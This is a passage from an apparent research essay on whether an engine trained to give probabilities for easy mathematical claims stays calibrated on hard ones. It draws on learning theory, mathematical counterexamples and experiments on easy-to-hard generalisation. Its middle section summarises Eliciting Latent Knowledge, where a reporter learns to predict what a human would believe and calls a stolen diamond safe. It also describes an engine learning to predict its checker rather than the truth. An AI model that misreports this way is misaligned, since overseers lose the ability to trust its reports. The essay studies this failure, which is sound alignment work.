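### From exact answers to probabilities

Most of these theorems are about recovering yes-or-no answers exactly, and all of them are about the worst case. An engine only has to give good probabilities, which can be much easier. In the single-exception example, an engine could give every unchecked claim a probability close to zero. It would never determine which rule is true, but out of a million hard claims, at most one would be true.

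The difficulty remains when an engine gives probabilities. Suppose two rules agree on every easy claim, but the first makes all the hard claims true and the second makes them all false. An engine trained on the easy claims receives the same training under either rule, so it gives the hard claims the same probabilities. If these average 70%, they are 30 percentage points too low under the first rule and 70 points too high under the second. Whatever the average is, it is off by at least 50 points under one of the rules.

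If a checker has confirmed a property for every number up to some bound, it seems reasonable for the probability that all numbers have the property to approach 100% as the bound rises. But according to a comment in the LessWrong discussion *sphere packing and logical uncertainty*, any computable way of assigning probabilities that always behaves like this must also let the probabilities of some other true sentences fall to zero.

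The worst case may be rare. Nobody arranged the whole numbers to hide exceptions just beyond the reach of computers, and how often such exceptions occur anyway is a separate question. The theorems also treat each claim as an item with a label, whereas a real engine reads the claim and may notice something that settles it, such as the outline of a proof. Its answer would then rest on reasoning as well as on its training record, but a checker who sees only the probability would still need a reason to trust that reasoning on hard claims.

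### Which of the fitting rules would training find?

Training produces one of the engines that fit the easy claims. The true rule is often the simplest one that fits, and people who expect good transfer often do so because they expect learning methods to favour simple rules. Engine C, for example, is engine B with an extra instruction about numbers above one million, so a method that favours simple rules would select B.

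Chen and colleagues proved that, for any limit on the complexity of the true rule, a learner that picks the simplest fitting rule does not need longer inputs than the best possible learner. If the inputs are shorter than the length that any learner needs, at least two allowed rules can fit the same data, and no method can tell which is true. Data up to that length eliminate every wrong rule that is at least as simple as the true one.

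This theorem is not enough to justify trusting an engine, for two reasons. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that finding the simplest fitting rule is intractable in general, and they study it because ordinary training is too hard to analyse. The checker also has to know how complex the true rule can be, since otherwise a new case may rule out the simplest rule that has fit so far and leave a slightly more complex one. A useful limit on that complexity would be hard to find if a good engine is as large and messy as Christiano expected.

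A preference for simple rules could even favour the wrong one. Christiano noted in *Learning and logic* that an engine trained on people's best guesses would learn to predict the guesses. An engine trained only on correct answers to easy claims might likewise learn to predict the checker, because on those claims the checker's conclusion matches the truth. If the checker can run a billion steps of computation per claim, an engine could learn to estimate the probability that a billion steps will confirm the claim. It would do perfectly well on every easy claim, but it would give a hard claim a probability near zero even if the claim were true, because a billion steps would not confirm it. It would also give the claim's negation a probability near zero. A careful checker could notice that inconsistency, but an engine that instead predicted which way the checker would guess could avoid it.

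*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this kind of failure in an AI system that guards a diamond. One part of the system predicts what a camera will show after a series of actions, and another part, the reporter, answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. People can grade the reporter only on scenes they understand. The reporter might learn to translate the predictor's calculations into words (direct translation), or it might learn to work out what a person watching the video would believe (human simulation). Both give the right answer to every training question, so they get the same score. If a thief steals the diamond and rigs the camera to keep showing it, the direct translator reports the theft, but the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

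Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible at first sight that training would find the translator, because the predictor has already done the work of understanding the scene. Many people in machine learning seem to share this hope. In *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano reports that a large fraction of the optimists he had talked to expected to find some way of getting capable models to report their beliefs honestly on harder questions. A summary in the comments gives the intuition behind this, which is that answering as well as one can seems much simpler than working out what a person would say. It also lists reasons for doubt:

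- If the training answers contain mistakes, a system that predicts people will reproduce the mistakes and get a better score than one that tells the truth.
- If the system already predicts people for some other purpose, it can reuse that ability, whereas it may have to build a translator from nothing.
- The easiest way to translate the system's concepts into human ones may lose information. *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* considers a system that does it by generating a video and asking what situation, in human terms, could have produced it. Anything that the video doesn't show drops out.

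An engine for mathematics has an advantage over the reporter on most of these points. The computed answers to easy claims should contain very few mistakes, and the engine has less to translate because a formal claim already has a precise meaning. But if the engine were built from a language model trained on human writing, it would start out able to predict fairly well what mathematicians tend to conclude.

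Trainers could try to favour the right rule by penalising features that they expect only the wrong rule to have. Christiano and colleagues considered several such penalties and looked for a case in which each would fail. A penalty on the computation a reporter uses fails when the predictor is large enough, because translation then takes more computation than simulating one person, which takes a fixed amount. They thought this penalty had some promise if the training questions were hard enough for the translator to gain from work the predictor had already done.

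"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalising a reporter for relying on the last things the predictor calculates. This is meant to favour a translator, which can answer as soon as the predictor has calculated that the thief takes the diamond, over a simulator, which apparently has to wait for the finished video. The penalty can fail if the thief rigs the camera before deciding whether to steal anything. The predictor can then calculate that a person watching will believe the diamond is safe before it can calculate whether the diamond is safe, so the simulator can answer first.

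The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a similar failure in a proposal to reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict or sensitive to the predictor's internal state. A human simulator can use that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations that fit the video. Its answers will then vary as required without being more accurate.

In this method, a penalty fails if it goes wrong in a single plausible case, however unlikely. The counterexamples therefore refute any guarantee based on simplicity or speed alone, but they don't show how often training would go wrong. Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which reporter gradient descent, the standard training method, would find. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* points out that many ways of reasoning other than the human simulator and the translator also answer every training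 question correctly, so showing that training would avoid the simulator would not show that it finds the translator.

Experiments could provide some evidence about what training tends to find. In the comments on *experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, one participant argues that if systems learned to give convincing answers but not honest ones, this would seriously challenge the most optimistic views about alignment. Another was already sceptical that feedback on easier decisions would carry over to important decisions that nobody can train a system on directly.

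## Do small cases in mathematics resemble large ones?

Mathematicians have been checking small cases for centuries, and for some patterns they later learned the truth about much larger ones. Their record is evidence about how often patterns in ordinary mathematics hold in every checked case and then fail, which theorems about the worst case don't show. This evidence applies whether a person or an engine does the extrapolating.

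### Pólya's conjecture

In 1919 George Pólya counted the prime factors of whole numbers, including repeats, so 12 = 2 · 2 · 3 has three. Of the numbers from 1 to 10, five have an odd number of prime factors (2, 3, 5, 7 and 8) and five have an even number (1, 4, 6, 9 and 10, since 1 has none and zero is even). Pólya found that for every n from 2 to 1,500, at least half of the numbers up to n have an odd number of prime factors, and he conjectured that this holds for all larger n too. In *Enumerative Induction in Mathematics*, the philosopher Alan Baker gives a rough argument for the conjecture. Every prime has an odd number of prime factors, namely one, and composite numbers seem equally likely to have an odd or an even number, so numbers with an odd number should be in the majority.

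In 1958 Haselgrove proved that Pólya's conjecture fails somewhere below e^832, a number with 362 digits. Two years later Lehman found a counterexample, 906,180,359, and in 1980 Tanaka showed that the smallest is 906,150,257.

Suppose an engine had predicted each case from the earlier ones, using Laplace's rule of succession. After k successes and no failures, the rule gives the next success a probability of (k + 1)/(k + 2). At 906,150,257 the engine would have given failure a probability of about 1 in 906 million, for a log score of −20.6, a penalty as large as the total for all the earlier cases.

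The same rule gives the general claim a much lower probability. The probability that the next m cases all succeed is (k + 1)/(k + m + 1), which is about one half when m equals k and approaches zero as m grows. An engine can therefore assign a probability near one to the next case and near zero to the claim that the pattern never breaks. An engine that gave the conjecture a probability of 99.9999% after 906 million successes would have had a log score of −13.8 on that one claim.

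Treating the cases as 906 million separate successes also exaggerates the evidence. Each new number changes the odd side's lead by exactly one, so a lead of 1,000 guarantees that the next 1,000 cases succeed. A case can fail for the first time only if the two sides were tied just before it, so at the first failure the even side led by one number, 453,075,129 to 453,075,128. An engine that had predicted only that each side would have half the numbers would have been wrong by less than a billionth.

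Mathematicians had reason to doubt the conjecture before Haselgrove disproved it. According to *The Distribution of Weighted Sums of the Liouville Function and Pólya's Conjecture* (2011), Ingham had shown that it would imply certain exact relations among the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, an infinite list of numbers that determines how the primes fluctuate. Such relations seemed unlikely, so the disproof was no great surprise. An engine trained only on whether the conjecture held for small n would not have had this argument.

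### Primes and the logarithmic integral

A similar reversal occurs with Engine B, which gives N a probability of 1/ln N of being prime. The sum of these probabilities up to x is almost exactly the logarithmic integral li(x), an estimate of π(x), the number of primes up to x. For x = 1,000,000, the estimate is about 78,628 and the true number is 78,498. *New bounds for the prime counting function π(x)* (2014) reports that Gauss found the estimate too high for every x up to three million and conjectured that it always is. In 1914 Littlewood proved that the estimate switches between too high and too low infinitely often as x grows.

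Nobody has found a specific x at which π(x) is larger than li(x). The best upper bound in the same paper for the first reversal is 1.4 × 10^316, and *An asymptotic upper bound on prime gaps* (2015) gives a computed lower bound of 10^14. The 2015 paper also tries to predict the first reversal by fitting a curve to the gap between π(x) and li(x) for x below 10^10. The fitted parameter α is about 1.3, and the curve crosses zero at e^(e^(e^α)), or about 10^17. But raising α to 1.8855 moves the crossing to about 10^316, and raising it to 2 moves the crossing beyond 10^702. A modest error in fitting α to small cases can therefore shift the prediction by hundreds of orders of magnitude.

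Rubinstein and Sarnak estimated how rare the reversals are. They used logarithmic density, which weights each number n by 1/n, so that the numbers from 10^6 to 10^7 count as much as those from 10^100 to 10^101. By this measure, π(x) exceeds li(x) for about 0.00000026 of all x, or roughly one in four million. The result depends on two unproved assumptions, that the Riemann hypothesis is true and that the zeros have no relations of the kind Pólya's conjecture would have required. *Primes in prime number races* (2018) proves under the same assumptions that the proportion is the same when x is restricted to primes.

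An engine trained on the computed range would have seen li(x) ahead every time. Whether this misleads it depends on the question:

- Asked whether li(x) is ahead for every x, it might give a probability near 100%, and the claim is false.
- Asked about one very large x, chosen so that every order of magnitude is equally likely, it should say about 99.99997%. An engine that said 100% would almost always be right, but a single reversal would make its log score minus infinity.
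- Asked for the share of primes, it could go on using 1/ln N. At 10^316, a gap of the size in Littlewood's proof is only about one part in 10^158 of the number of primes.

The form of a question also does not show where its exceptions begin. Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, and mathematicians estimate their number with an integral similar to the one for ordinary primes. *The Skewes number for twin primes* (2011) found almost half a million crossings between the count and the estimate in the range it computed. The count and estimate for ordinary primes do not cross in that range.

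### The average rank of elliptic curves

The third case concerns a frequency from the start. An elliptic curve has an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, where a and b can be whole numbers. Some curves have finitely many rational points, meaning points with rational coordinates, and others have infinitely many. A curve's rank is the number of independent rational points of infinite order on it, and the curve has infinitely many rational points exactly when its rank is at least 1.

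Mathematicians widely expect that, in the long run, half of all elliptic curves have rank 0 and half have rank 1, while the share with higher rank shrinks to zero, which would make the average rank 1/2. They call this the minimalist conjecture because about half the curves should have odd rank, and 1 is the smallest odd rank.

*Average Ranks of Elliptic Curves* (Bektemirov, Mazur and colleagues, 2006) compared the conjecture with data on more than 100 million curves whose conductor, a whole number that measures a curve's complexity, was below 10^8. About two thirds of the curves had infinitely many rational points, and this share was nearly flat across the range. *Databases of Elliptic Curves Ordered by Height and Distributions of Selmer Groups* (Balakrishnan, Ho and colleagues, 2016) gives the average rank of these curves as 0.865, compared with 0.728 for curves of conductor up to 360,000.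 An engine trained on these tables would therefore have learned from an average that was too high and still rising.

Bektemirov and colleagues argued that the data and the conjecture could both be right. One of them, Mark Watkins, had predicted how many curves of even rank have infinitely many rational points. If X is a limit on the discriminant, another measure of size, this number should grow like X^(19/24) (ln X)^(3/8). The number of all curves should grow like X^(20/24), so the share with even rank of 2 or more is proportional to

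(ln X)^(3/8) / X^(1/24)

This share tends to zero, but very slowly. Without the logarithm, X would have to grow about 17 million times larger to halve the share. With the logarithm, the share rises until X is about 8,000, and between 10^6 and 10^8 it falls by only 8% of its value. Bektemirov and colleagues plotted the predicted count up to 10^8, and it looked like a straight line, as it would if the share were constant. They concluded that they could not tell from the data whether the share of curves with infinitely many points tends to 1/2 or 2/3.

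Balakrishnan and colleagues later listed every curve up to a given height, a measure of the size of a and b. Their database contains 238,764,310 curves, and they added random samples of 100,000 curves at greater heights:

| Curves | Average rank |
|---|---|
| All with height up to 10^8 | 0.905 |
| All with height up to 10^9 | 0.908 |
| All with height up to 10^10 | 0.905 |
| All with height up to 2.7 × 10^10 | 0.902 |
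| Sample between 10^11 and 2 × 10^11 | 0.888 |
| Sample between 10^13 and 2 × 10^13 | 0.861 |
| Sample between 10^16 and 2 × 10^16 | 0.813 |

The average rank turns downward at a height of about 6 × 10^8. The database was the first to show this, although about a fifth of its recorded ranks depend on unproved conjectures. The figures aren't directly comparable with those for curves ordered by conductor, but the fall supports the minimalist conjecture. It is far from a proof, since the average is still well above the predicted 1/2 even in the last sample.

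An engine that learned the overall frequencies in this database would assign a probability of 67.3% to a curve having infinitely many rational points. In the highest sample 63.6% do, so it would be off by less than 4 percentage points there. If the minimalist conjecture is true, its error would eventually grow to about 17 points, which would add 0.03 to a Brier score of 0.25. This miscalibration is real but much milder than certainty about a false universal claim. The engine would be further off about rank 2 and above, to which it would assign a probability of 19.9% while the true share approached zero. *Arithmetic Statistics* (2023) says of this question that conductors below 10^8 may tempt people into guesses that are "not only wrong, but qualitatively wrong".

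Learning the trend would help only for a while. In the samples, the average rank falls by about 0.015 each time the height grows tenfold. A straight line through them reaches 1/2 at a height of about 10^37 and falls below zero, which is impossible for a rank, at about 10^70. Theory can also rule out some extrapolations before the data do. Bhargava and Shankar proved that the average rank of curves ordered by height is at most 0.885 in the long run, so extrapolating the database's average of 0.902 indefinitely would contradict their theorem.

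### Guy's strong law of small numbers

In these three cases the quantities change slowly, but small numbers can also mislead by coincidence. In a 1988 paper, the mathematician Richard Guy collected 35 patterns that seem to appear in small examples, many of which break down later. He used them to support what he called the strong law of small numbers, which says that "There aren't enough small numbers to meet the many demands" made of them. People define many sequences, and most begin with small numbers, so some start the same way by coincidence.

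In an example on MathWorld, rounding e^((n−1)/2) up to a whole number for n = 0 to 9 gives 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34 and 55. These are the first ten Fibonacci numbers, where each term after the first two is the sum of the two before it. The next Fibonacci number is 89, but the formula gives 91. The two sequences grow by similar factors, about 1.649 and 1.618 per step, and rounding hides the difference at first. By n = 100 the formula's value is about 5.5 times the corresponding Fibonacci number. An engine trained on only the first ten terms could easily learn the wrong rule.

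Small numbers are also unusual. MathWorld's *Small Number* notes that 10% of the first 100 numbers are squares and 25% are primes, and both shares shrink towards zero as the range grows. PrimePages' *law of small numbers* advises looking for a proof, or at least a heuristic argument such as an estimate that assumes independence, before conjecturing that a pattern continues.

### Can checked cases support a general claim?

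Philosophers disagree about how far checked cases support a claim about every whole number. Baker argued in *Is There A Problem Of Induction For Mathematics?* (2007) that they give no support. He drew on Gottlob Frege, who wrote in 1884 that a number's position in the sequence affects its properties, whereas physical laws hold equally at every place and time. For example, no number from 200 to 300 has more than eight prime factors, counting repeats, but 10^10 has twenty. We can check only numbers small enough to write with ordinary exponents, and infinitely many numbers are too large for that. Baker concluded that the checked cases are an infinitely small part of the whole and are always biased toward small numbers, when size is known to matter.

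Paseau (2021), in *Arithmetic, enumerative induction and size bias*, describes Walsh and Waxman's reply to the objection that small numbers are a biased sample. They argue that scientists also generalise from a biased sample, because everything they observe is close to us in space and time, and few people reject science for that reason. Baker answers that smallness belongs to the number itself, while closeness depends on where the observer is. We also have evidence that size changes how numbers behave, and no comparable evidence about closeness. Paseau is sympathetic to Walsh and Waxman but thinks their reply doesn't settle the matter.

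D'Alessandro attacked Baker's evidence. Baker's only example of a pattern that might hold for every number we can write down but fail for larger ones was the inequality π(x) < li(x). The example doesn't work, because the inequality is known to fail first below a bound near 10^316, and a number of that size is easy to write.

Paseau himself points out that mathematicians rarely have only the checked cases to go on. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number from 4 onwards is the sum of two primes, and computers have confirmed it up to 4 × 10^18. A rough calculation from the density of primes suggests that a typical even number up to 2N is such a sum in about N/(ln N)² ways. That is about 3 ways for numbers up to 100, and about 10^15 ways for numbers up to 4 × 10^18. A counterexample would have no such sum, so small numbers are the most likely counterexamples, and checking them gives better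 evidence than the size of the sample suggests. A perfect number is the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3. For the conjecture that all perfect numbers are even, Paseau thinks the early cases are the least likely to be counterexamples. Mathematicians have proved that any odd perfect number must exceed 10^1500.

In *Enumerative Induction in Mathematics*, Baker still holds that small numbers are a biased sample, but he now thinks the bias usually makes them a harsher test. If a thousand professional athletes all stay within a proposed limit on human strength, that supports the limit better than a thousand people chosen at random would. Similarly, the numbers up to 1,000 include the smallest examples of most properties that interest mathematicians, and many numbers with rare combinations of properties, such as 144, which is both a square and a Fibonacci number. General claims often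 fail in such cases. He adds that mathematicians usually check the smallest numbers first and rarely sample larger ones, even when sampling would be easy.

He claims only that such a check gives some support, perhaps enough to make it reasonable to look for a proof. Pólya's conjecture doesn't contradict this, since evidence can support a false claim. But an engine has to quantify the support, and the argument works best for claims that would fail because of some special property of a number. Pólya's conjecture and the inequality for li(x) fail instead because a running total drifts and eventually crosses a threshold, and the smallest primes and squares reveal little about when. Baker allows for exceptions when larger numbers are more likely to break the rule. For example, the claim that no number is the sum of two cubes in three different ways first fails at 87,539,319.

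### The patterns that persist

These examples can't show how often patterns fail, because people chose them for failing. Guy collected patterns that mislead, and textbooks repeat the story of π(x) and li(x) because the reversal is surprising. A pattern that holds for the first thousand cases and for all the rest attracts less attention, especially if someone soon proves it. In *Why the Cautionary Tales Supplied by Richard Guy's Strong Law* (2016), the mathematician Doron Zeilberger warned against overstating such examples.

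Selection also hides some failures, because nobody can count a pattern as a failure if it first fails beyond the reach of computers and theory. To estimate the true failure rate, someone would have to list many patterns before knowing how they turn out, and even then some would remain undecided.

The database of Balakrishnan and colleagues allows a small comparison that depends less on fame, because it records several quantities for the same curves. One is the sign of a curve, which should be +1 if its rank is even and −1 if its rank is odd. Another is the size of its 2-Selmer group, which is finite and gives an upper bound on the rank.

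| Quantity | Height up to 2.7 × 10^10 | Sample near 10^16 | Long-run value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of curves with sign +1 | 49.995% | not given | 50% (conjectured) |
| Average size of the 2-Selmer group | 2.67 | 2.90 | 3 (proved) |
| Average rank | 0.902 | 0.813 | 0.5 (conjectured) |
| Share with rank 2 or more | 19.9% | 15.5% | 0% (conjectured) |

The signs have almost reached their expected long-run value, the 2-Selmer groups are approaching theirs, and the ranks are still far from theirs. A checker could not have told these cases apart by looking for quantities that had stopped changing. The average rank fell only from 0.908 to 0.902 between heights of 10^9 and 2.7 × 10^10, so it would have seemed to settle near 0.9.

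## How do trained models do on problems harder than those they learned from?

Researchers can test transfer directly by training a model on easier problems and measuring how much worse it does on harder ones whose answers they know. Most of these experiments use language models, which first learn to predict text from a huge collection of writing (pretraining) and then get a short round of further training on a particular task (fine-tuning). Most measure accuracy, the share of answers that are right. An engine can become less certain on harder claims, but its probabilities have to stay calibrated, and fewer experiments have measured calibration.

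### Two hopeful results from 2024

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) compared language models trained on easy questions with the same models trained on hard ones. One comparison used science test questions from grades 3 to 5 as the easy set and from grade 8 as the hard set. Another compared high-school questions with college ones, and a third compared word problems that took two or three steps to solve with ones that took six to eleven.

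They measured how much of the benefit of hard training a model could get from easy training:

share recovered = (E − U) / (H − U)

U, E and H are all accuracies on the hard questions: U without any training, E after training on easy questions, and H after training on hard ones. If U is 40%, E is 48% and H is 50%, training on easy questions gives 80% of the benefit of training on hard ones. In most of the experiments, this share was between 70% and 100%, for models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

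Some of this "training" consisted of only eight or ten solved examples placed before the question, and ten high-school problems can't teach a model college physics. Hase and colleagues suggest that the examples draw out knowledge the model already has, and that easy examples do this about as well as hard ones. If so, easy training would help an engine with hard claims only when pretraining had already taught it how to estimate them. Also, because the measure is relative, easy training can recover 80% of the benefit, as in the example above, while the model still gets more than half of the hard questions wrong.

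In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a model to score proposed solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition problems with five levels of difficulty. This evaluator learned from human annotations on problems at levels 1 to 3, and then scored solutions to problems at levels 4 and 5. A 34-billion-parameter model wrote 1,024 solutions to each problem. Using the evaluator's scores to choose among them gave an accuracy of 52.5% on MATH500, a sample of 500 problems from all five levels.

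An evaluator is similar to an engine because both judge what somebody else has proposed. But an evaluator only needs to rank solutions correctly to pick the best one. If its scores were all 30 points too high on hard problems, it would still pick the same solutions, whereas an engine with that fault would be badly miscalibrated.

### Ten levels of difficulty

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much less transfer. They measured difficulty with item response theory, which test designers use to rate exam questions and students at the same time. Here the students are language models. Each model has an ability θ, each question has a difficulty β, and

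P(the model answers correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

Kordi and colleagues collected published results for more than 4,000 models on each of six benchmarks, and fitted the model abilities and question difficulties that best explained which models had answered which questions correctly. The difficulty ratings don't depend on how hard people find the questions. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance is 88% if the model's ability is 2 higher than the difficulty, and 12% if it is 2 lower.

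They then sorted the questions in each benchmark into ten equal groups by difficulty, fine-tuned a model on one group at a time, and tested it on the other nine. They repeated this with seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, and compared each result with the same model's accuracy before fine-tuning.

On MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions from many subjects, training on the easiest group helped with the neighbouring groups, but results worsened quickly from about the middle of the difficulty range. On ARC, which has school science questions, training on any group changed almost nothing. On GSM8K, which has word problems, Qwen models improved moderately across groups, while Llama models did not improve on most of them. Gains generally shrank as the difficulty gap between the training and test groups grew, and when the gap was large, fine-tuning sometimes made a model worse.

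Some of these groups are small. MuSR, the smallest benchmark, has 756 questions, or about 76 per group, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. MMLU-Pro has about 1,200 questions per group and a standard error of about 1.4 points, so its results are the most reliable of the six.

### Why do these results disagree?

Kordi and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to how "hard" is defined. Most measures in the earlier work reflect what is hard for people, such as a question's grade level or the number of steps in its solution. The questions that are hard for language models are often different. The correlation between the number of steps and the difficulty for models is 0.49 in GSM8K and −0.08 in MATH, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. A set of questions that are hard for people may therefore include many that are easy for models,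 and success on those is weak evidence of transfer.

This can't be the whole explanation. Hase and colleagues confirmed that their models were less accurate on the hard questions under all seven of their definitions of hardness. One of those definitions was based on how poorly models predict the answer, and the share recovered was high under that one too.

The two studies also divided the range of difficulty differently. With two or three groups, many "easy" and "hard" questions differ little in difficulty, while ten groups allow a test across a much wider gap. Hase and colleagues noted that transfer may begin to decline when the gap is large enough.

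The two studies also reported different quantities. If a model gets 50% of the hard questions right before training, 51% after hard training and 50.8% after easy training, Hase and colleagues would report that easy training recovered 80% of the gain from hard training, which sounds like strong transfer. Kordi and colleagues would report a gain of 0.8 points, which looks like almost none. Fine-tuning may also have had less room to improve the models Kordi and colleagues used, because those had already been trained to follow instructions, whereas the main results of Hase and colleagues come from a model that had not.

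Neither definition matches what makes a claim hard for an engine's checker. The checker can't compute the first digit of 3↑↑↑3, but it is easy to give a good probability for that digit. A language model may get the middle digit of the product of two 50-digit numbers wrong, though a checker can compute it instantly. The closest measure of checker difficulty in these experiments is the number of steps a problem takes.

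### Longer problems of the same kind

Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, used planning problems with varying numbers of steps. Each problem lists the steps, how long they take and which must come before others, and the task is to find the shortest possible total time. For example, if pasta can cook for 10 minutes while a sauce simmers for 20, and mixing them then takes 5 minutes, the answer is 25 minutes. A problem's complexity is the number of steps plus the number of links between them.

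They trained Qwen models on 802 problems of complexity 14 or lower and tested them on a range that included more complex ones. They tried four training methods:

- The simplest method trained the model on each problem and its final answer, with no reasoning in between.
- Distillation trained it on correct worked solutions written by a larger model.
- A third method trained it repeatedly on those of its own worked solutions that reached the right answer.
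- Reinforcement learning had it write 16 solutions to each problem and rewarded the correct ones.

Every method except the simplest improved accuracy on the harder problems, and reinforcement learning did best. The simplest method is the closest to Christiano's, which trains an engine by showing it a claim and then the verdict. But reinforcement learning also needs only the final answer to each training problem, so a checker could use it to train an engine on easy claims. The result suggests that an engine would transfer better to hard claims if it worked through each claim before giving a probability.

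The same models had much more trouble with a change of format. Fangru Lin and colleagues wrote each planning problem in ordinary language, as a graph and as computer code. Training on one format often gave almost no improvement on another, or even made the model worse. After training on graphs, a small model given a problem in words tended to add up all the times, which would give 35 minutes for the pasta. Further training in the new format fixed much of the problem. A checker could train an engine on new formats in the same way, because easy claims come in every format, but it has no hard claims to train the engine on.

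### Adding longer numbers

Christiano had conceded that a system trained to multiply short numbers might learn the actual rule, and addition is simpler than multiplication. Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021), in *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, tested whether models learn the rule for addition. They used models that were small by current standards and wrote the answer without any working. To make the task easier, they labelled each digit with its power of ten, so 832 became "8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0".

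In one experiment, models trained on numbers of up to 50 digits were tested on numbers of up to 60 digits, about 90% of which had the full 60. For comparison, other models were trained on numbers of up to 60 digits.

| Parameters | Trained up to 60 digits | Trained up to 50 digits | Trained up to 50 digits, last digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 99.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 220 million | 100% | 86.2% | 0.0% |
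| 770 million | 99.9% | 44.2% | 0.3% |
| 3 billion | 100% | 98.8% | 97.4% |

The first column shows that all four models could learn to add 60-digit numbers. Without training examples of that length, only the largest did so reliably. The models in the last column wrote the answer from right to left, as people do on paper. They transferred worse to longer numbers, even though this order ought to be easier, since each digit depends only on two digits and a carry.

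The largest model's success depended on training with long numbers. When Nogueira and colleagues trained the three larger models on numbers of up to 15 digits, all three scored zero on 20-digit numbers. A model trained on up to 30 digits got between 20% and 50% of 60-digit sums right, whether it had seen 100,000 examples or 10 million. Andy Yang and colleagues cite this as part of growing evidence that more parameters and more examples often don't determine whether a model can handle longer inputs.

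One of the odd mistakes was in a 60-digit sum. A model wrote the positions from 10^60 down to 10^38 in the right order, then skipped to 10^27 and continued correctly to the end, leaving ten digits out of the middle of the answer.

During training, accuracy on familiar lengths always rose to 100%, but accuracy on longer numbers rose for a while and then began to fall. When the fall began varied dramatically between runs that differed only in the random choice of training examples. This is the most worrying part for a checker, because one who could test only the familiar lengths couldn't tell when to stop training.

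### A rough rule that transfers

A rough rule can give good probabilities for large numbers. A number is squarefree if no square larger than 1 divides it, so 30 is squarefree, but 12 is not because 4 divides it. Nobody knows a general test that is much faster than factoring, so it is hard to tell whether many large numbers are squarefree. In the long run, about 60.8% of all numbers (6/π²) are squarefree.

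A model that learned to look only at a number's last two digits could tell whether 4 divides it. If it does, the number is certainly not squarefree. If it doesn't, the number is squarefree with a frequency of 8/π², or about 81.1%. The accuracy of a model that gave these two probabilities would stay at about 86%, even on numbers with 100 digits, because the two frequencies do not depend on size. The models that learned addition, by contrast, were almost perfect within their training range but could fail completely a few digits beyond it.

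The same rule gives calibrated probabilities for the Möbius function μ(n), which is 0 if n is not squarefree, and otherwise 1 or −1 depending on whether n has an even or odd number of prime factors. For a number not divisible by 4, the probabilities are about 18.9% for 0 and 40.5% each for 1 and −1. These probabilities also hold for large numbers in the long run. As with the first digits of powers of 3, we can trust them because of theorems, not because of the model's record.

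### Does stated confidence transfer?

In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter OpenAI model that often made arithmetic mistakes, to state its confidence. After answering a question such as "What is 952 − 55?", it gave the probability that its answer was right. The training set had about 10,000 questions, mostly addition and subtraction. The target for each question was GPT-3's accuracy on questions of that type, so if it got 61% of such subtractions right, the target was 61%.

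They then tested the model on two new sets of questions. Multiply-divide covered multiplication, division and related tasks. Multi-answer had questions with many right answers, such as "Name any prime number smaller than 100". They compared the stated percentage with three other sources of a probability:

| Source of the probability | Multi-answer: Brier score | Multi-answer: calibration error | Multiply-divide: Brier score | Multiply-divide: calibration error |
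|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage stated by the trained model | 0.220 | 16.4 points | 0.155 | 19.0 points |
| Probability of the word "True", after training | 0.337 | 38.4 points | 0.117 | 7.1 points |
| Probability of the answer's own text, no training | 0.374 | 33.7 points | 0.104 | 9.4 points |
| One fixed number for every question | 0.341 | 31.1 points | 0.153 | 8.5 points |

The fixed number is the one that scores best on the training questions, so its calibration error shows how much GPT-3's accuracy changed between training and test. Its Brier scores imply that GPT-3 got about 26% of the training questions right, 58% of Multi-answer and 18% of Multiply-divide. Multi-answer was therefore much easier for GPT-3 than the training questions, and Multiply-divide was slightly harder.

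The stated percentages clearly beat everything else on the easier set, but an engine has to transfer to harder problems. On the harder set, they had about the same Brier score as the fixed number and more than twice its calibration error. A second comparison in the paper gives them a better Brier score (0.127) and calibration error (10.6 points) on that set, which would put them ahead of the fixed number on the Brier score but still behind it on calibration.

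The model in the second row of the table is the closest to a logical uncertainty engine. It saw a question with a proposed answer and learned to give the probability that the answer was right, scored by the log score. It was off by 7 points on the harder set and 38 points on the easier one. Good calibration on one new kind of question therefore did not show that the model would be calibrated on another.

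In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues trained models of up to 52 billion parameters to predict whether they could answer a question. For each trivia question, they had a model write 30 answers and used the share that were right as the training target. The largest model was very well calibrated on new trivia questions. On other tasks its calibration was often poor, and most of its probabilities were too low.

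After training on trivia alone, the model still put arithmetic problems in nearly the right order of difficulty. Given one random problem that it could solve and one that it couldn't, it gave the first a higher probability about 93% of the time. But its Brier score on arithmetic was 0.194, which improved to 0.042 when the training included arithmetic. Its probabilities had been on the wrong scale, and a checker needs known answers to set the right one.

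The direction of the error can also change with the training data. Kadavath and colleagues tested a model on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, without ever training it to predict its success on them. After training on trivia alone, the model was mostly underconfident about these problems. Adding three other tasks to the training improved its Brier score on GSM8K from 0.200 to 0.121 but made it overconfident. A checker who had learned to raise the first model's probabilities would have made the second model's calibration worse by doing the same.

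Models are not always worse calibrated on harder tasks. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of multiple-choice tasks, Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable relation between a model's accuracy on a task and its calibration. Larger models were better calibrated, but calibration also depended strongly on the format of the questions. Replacing one of the options with "none of the above" made it significantly worse.

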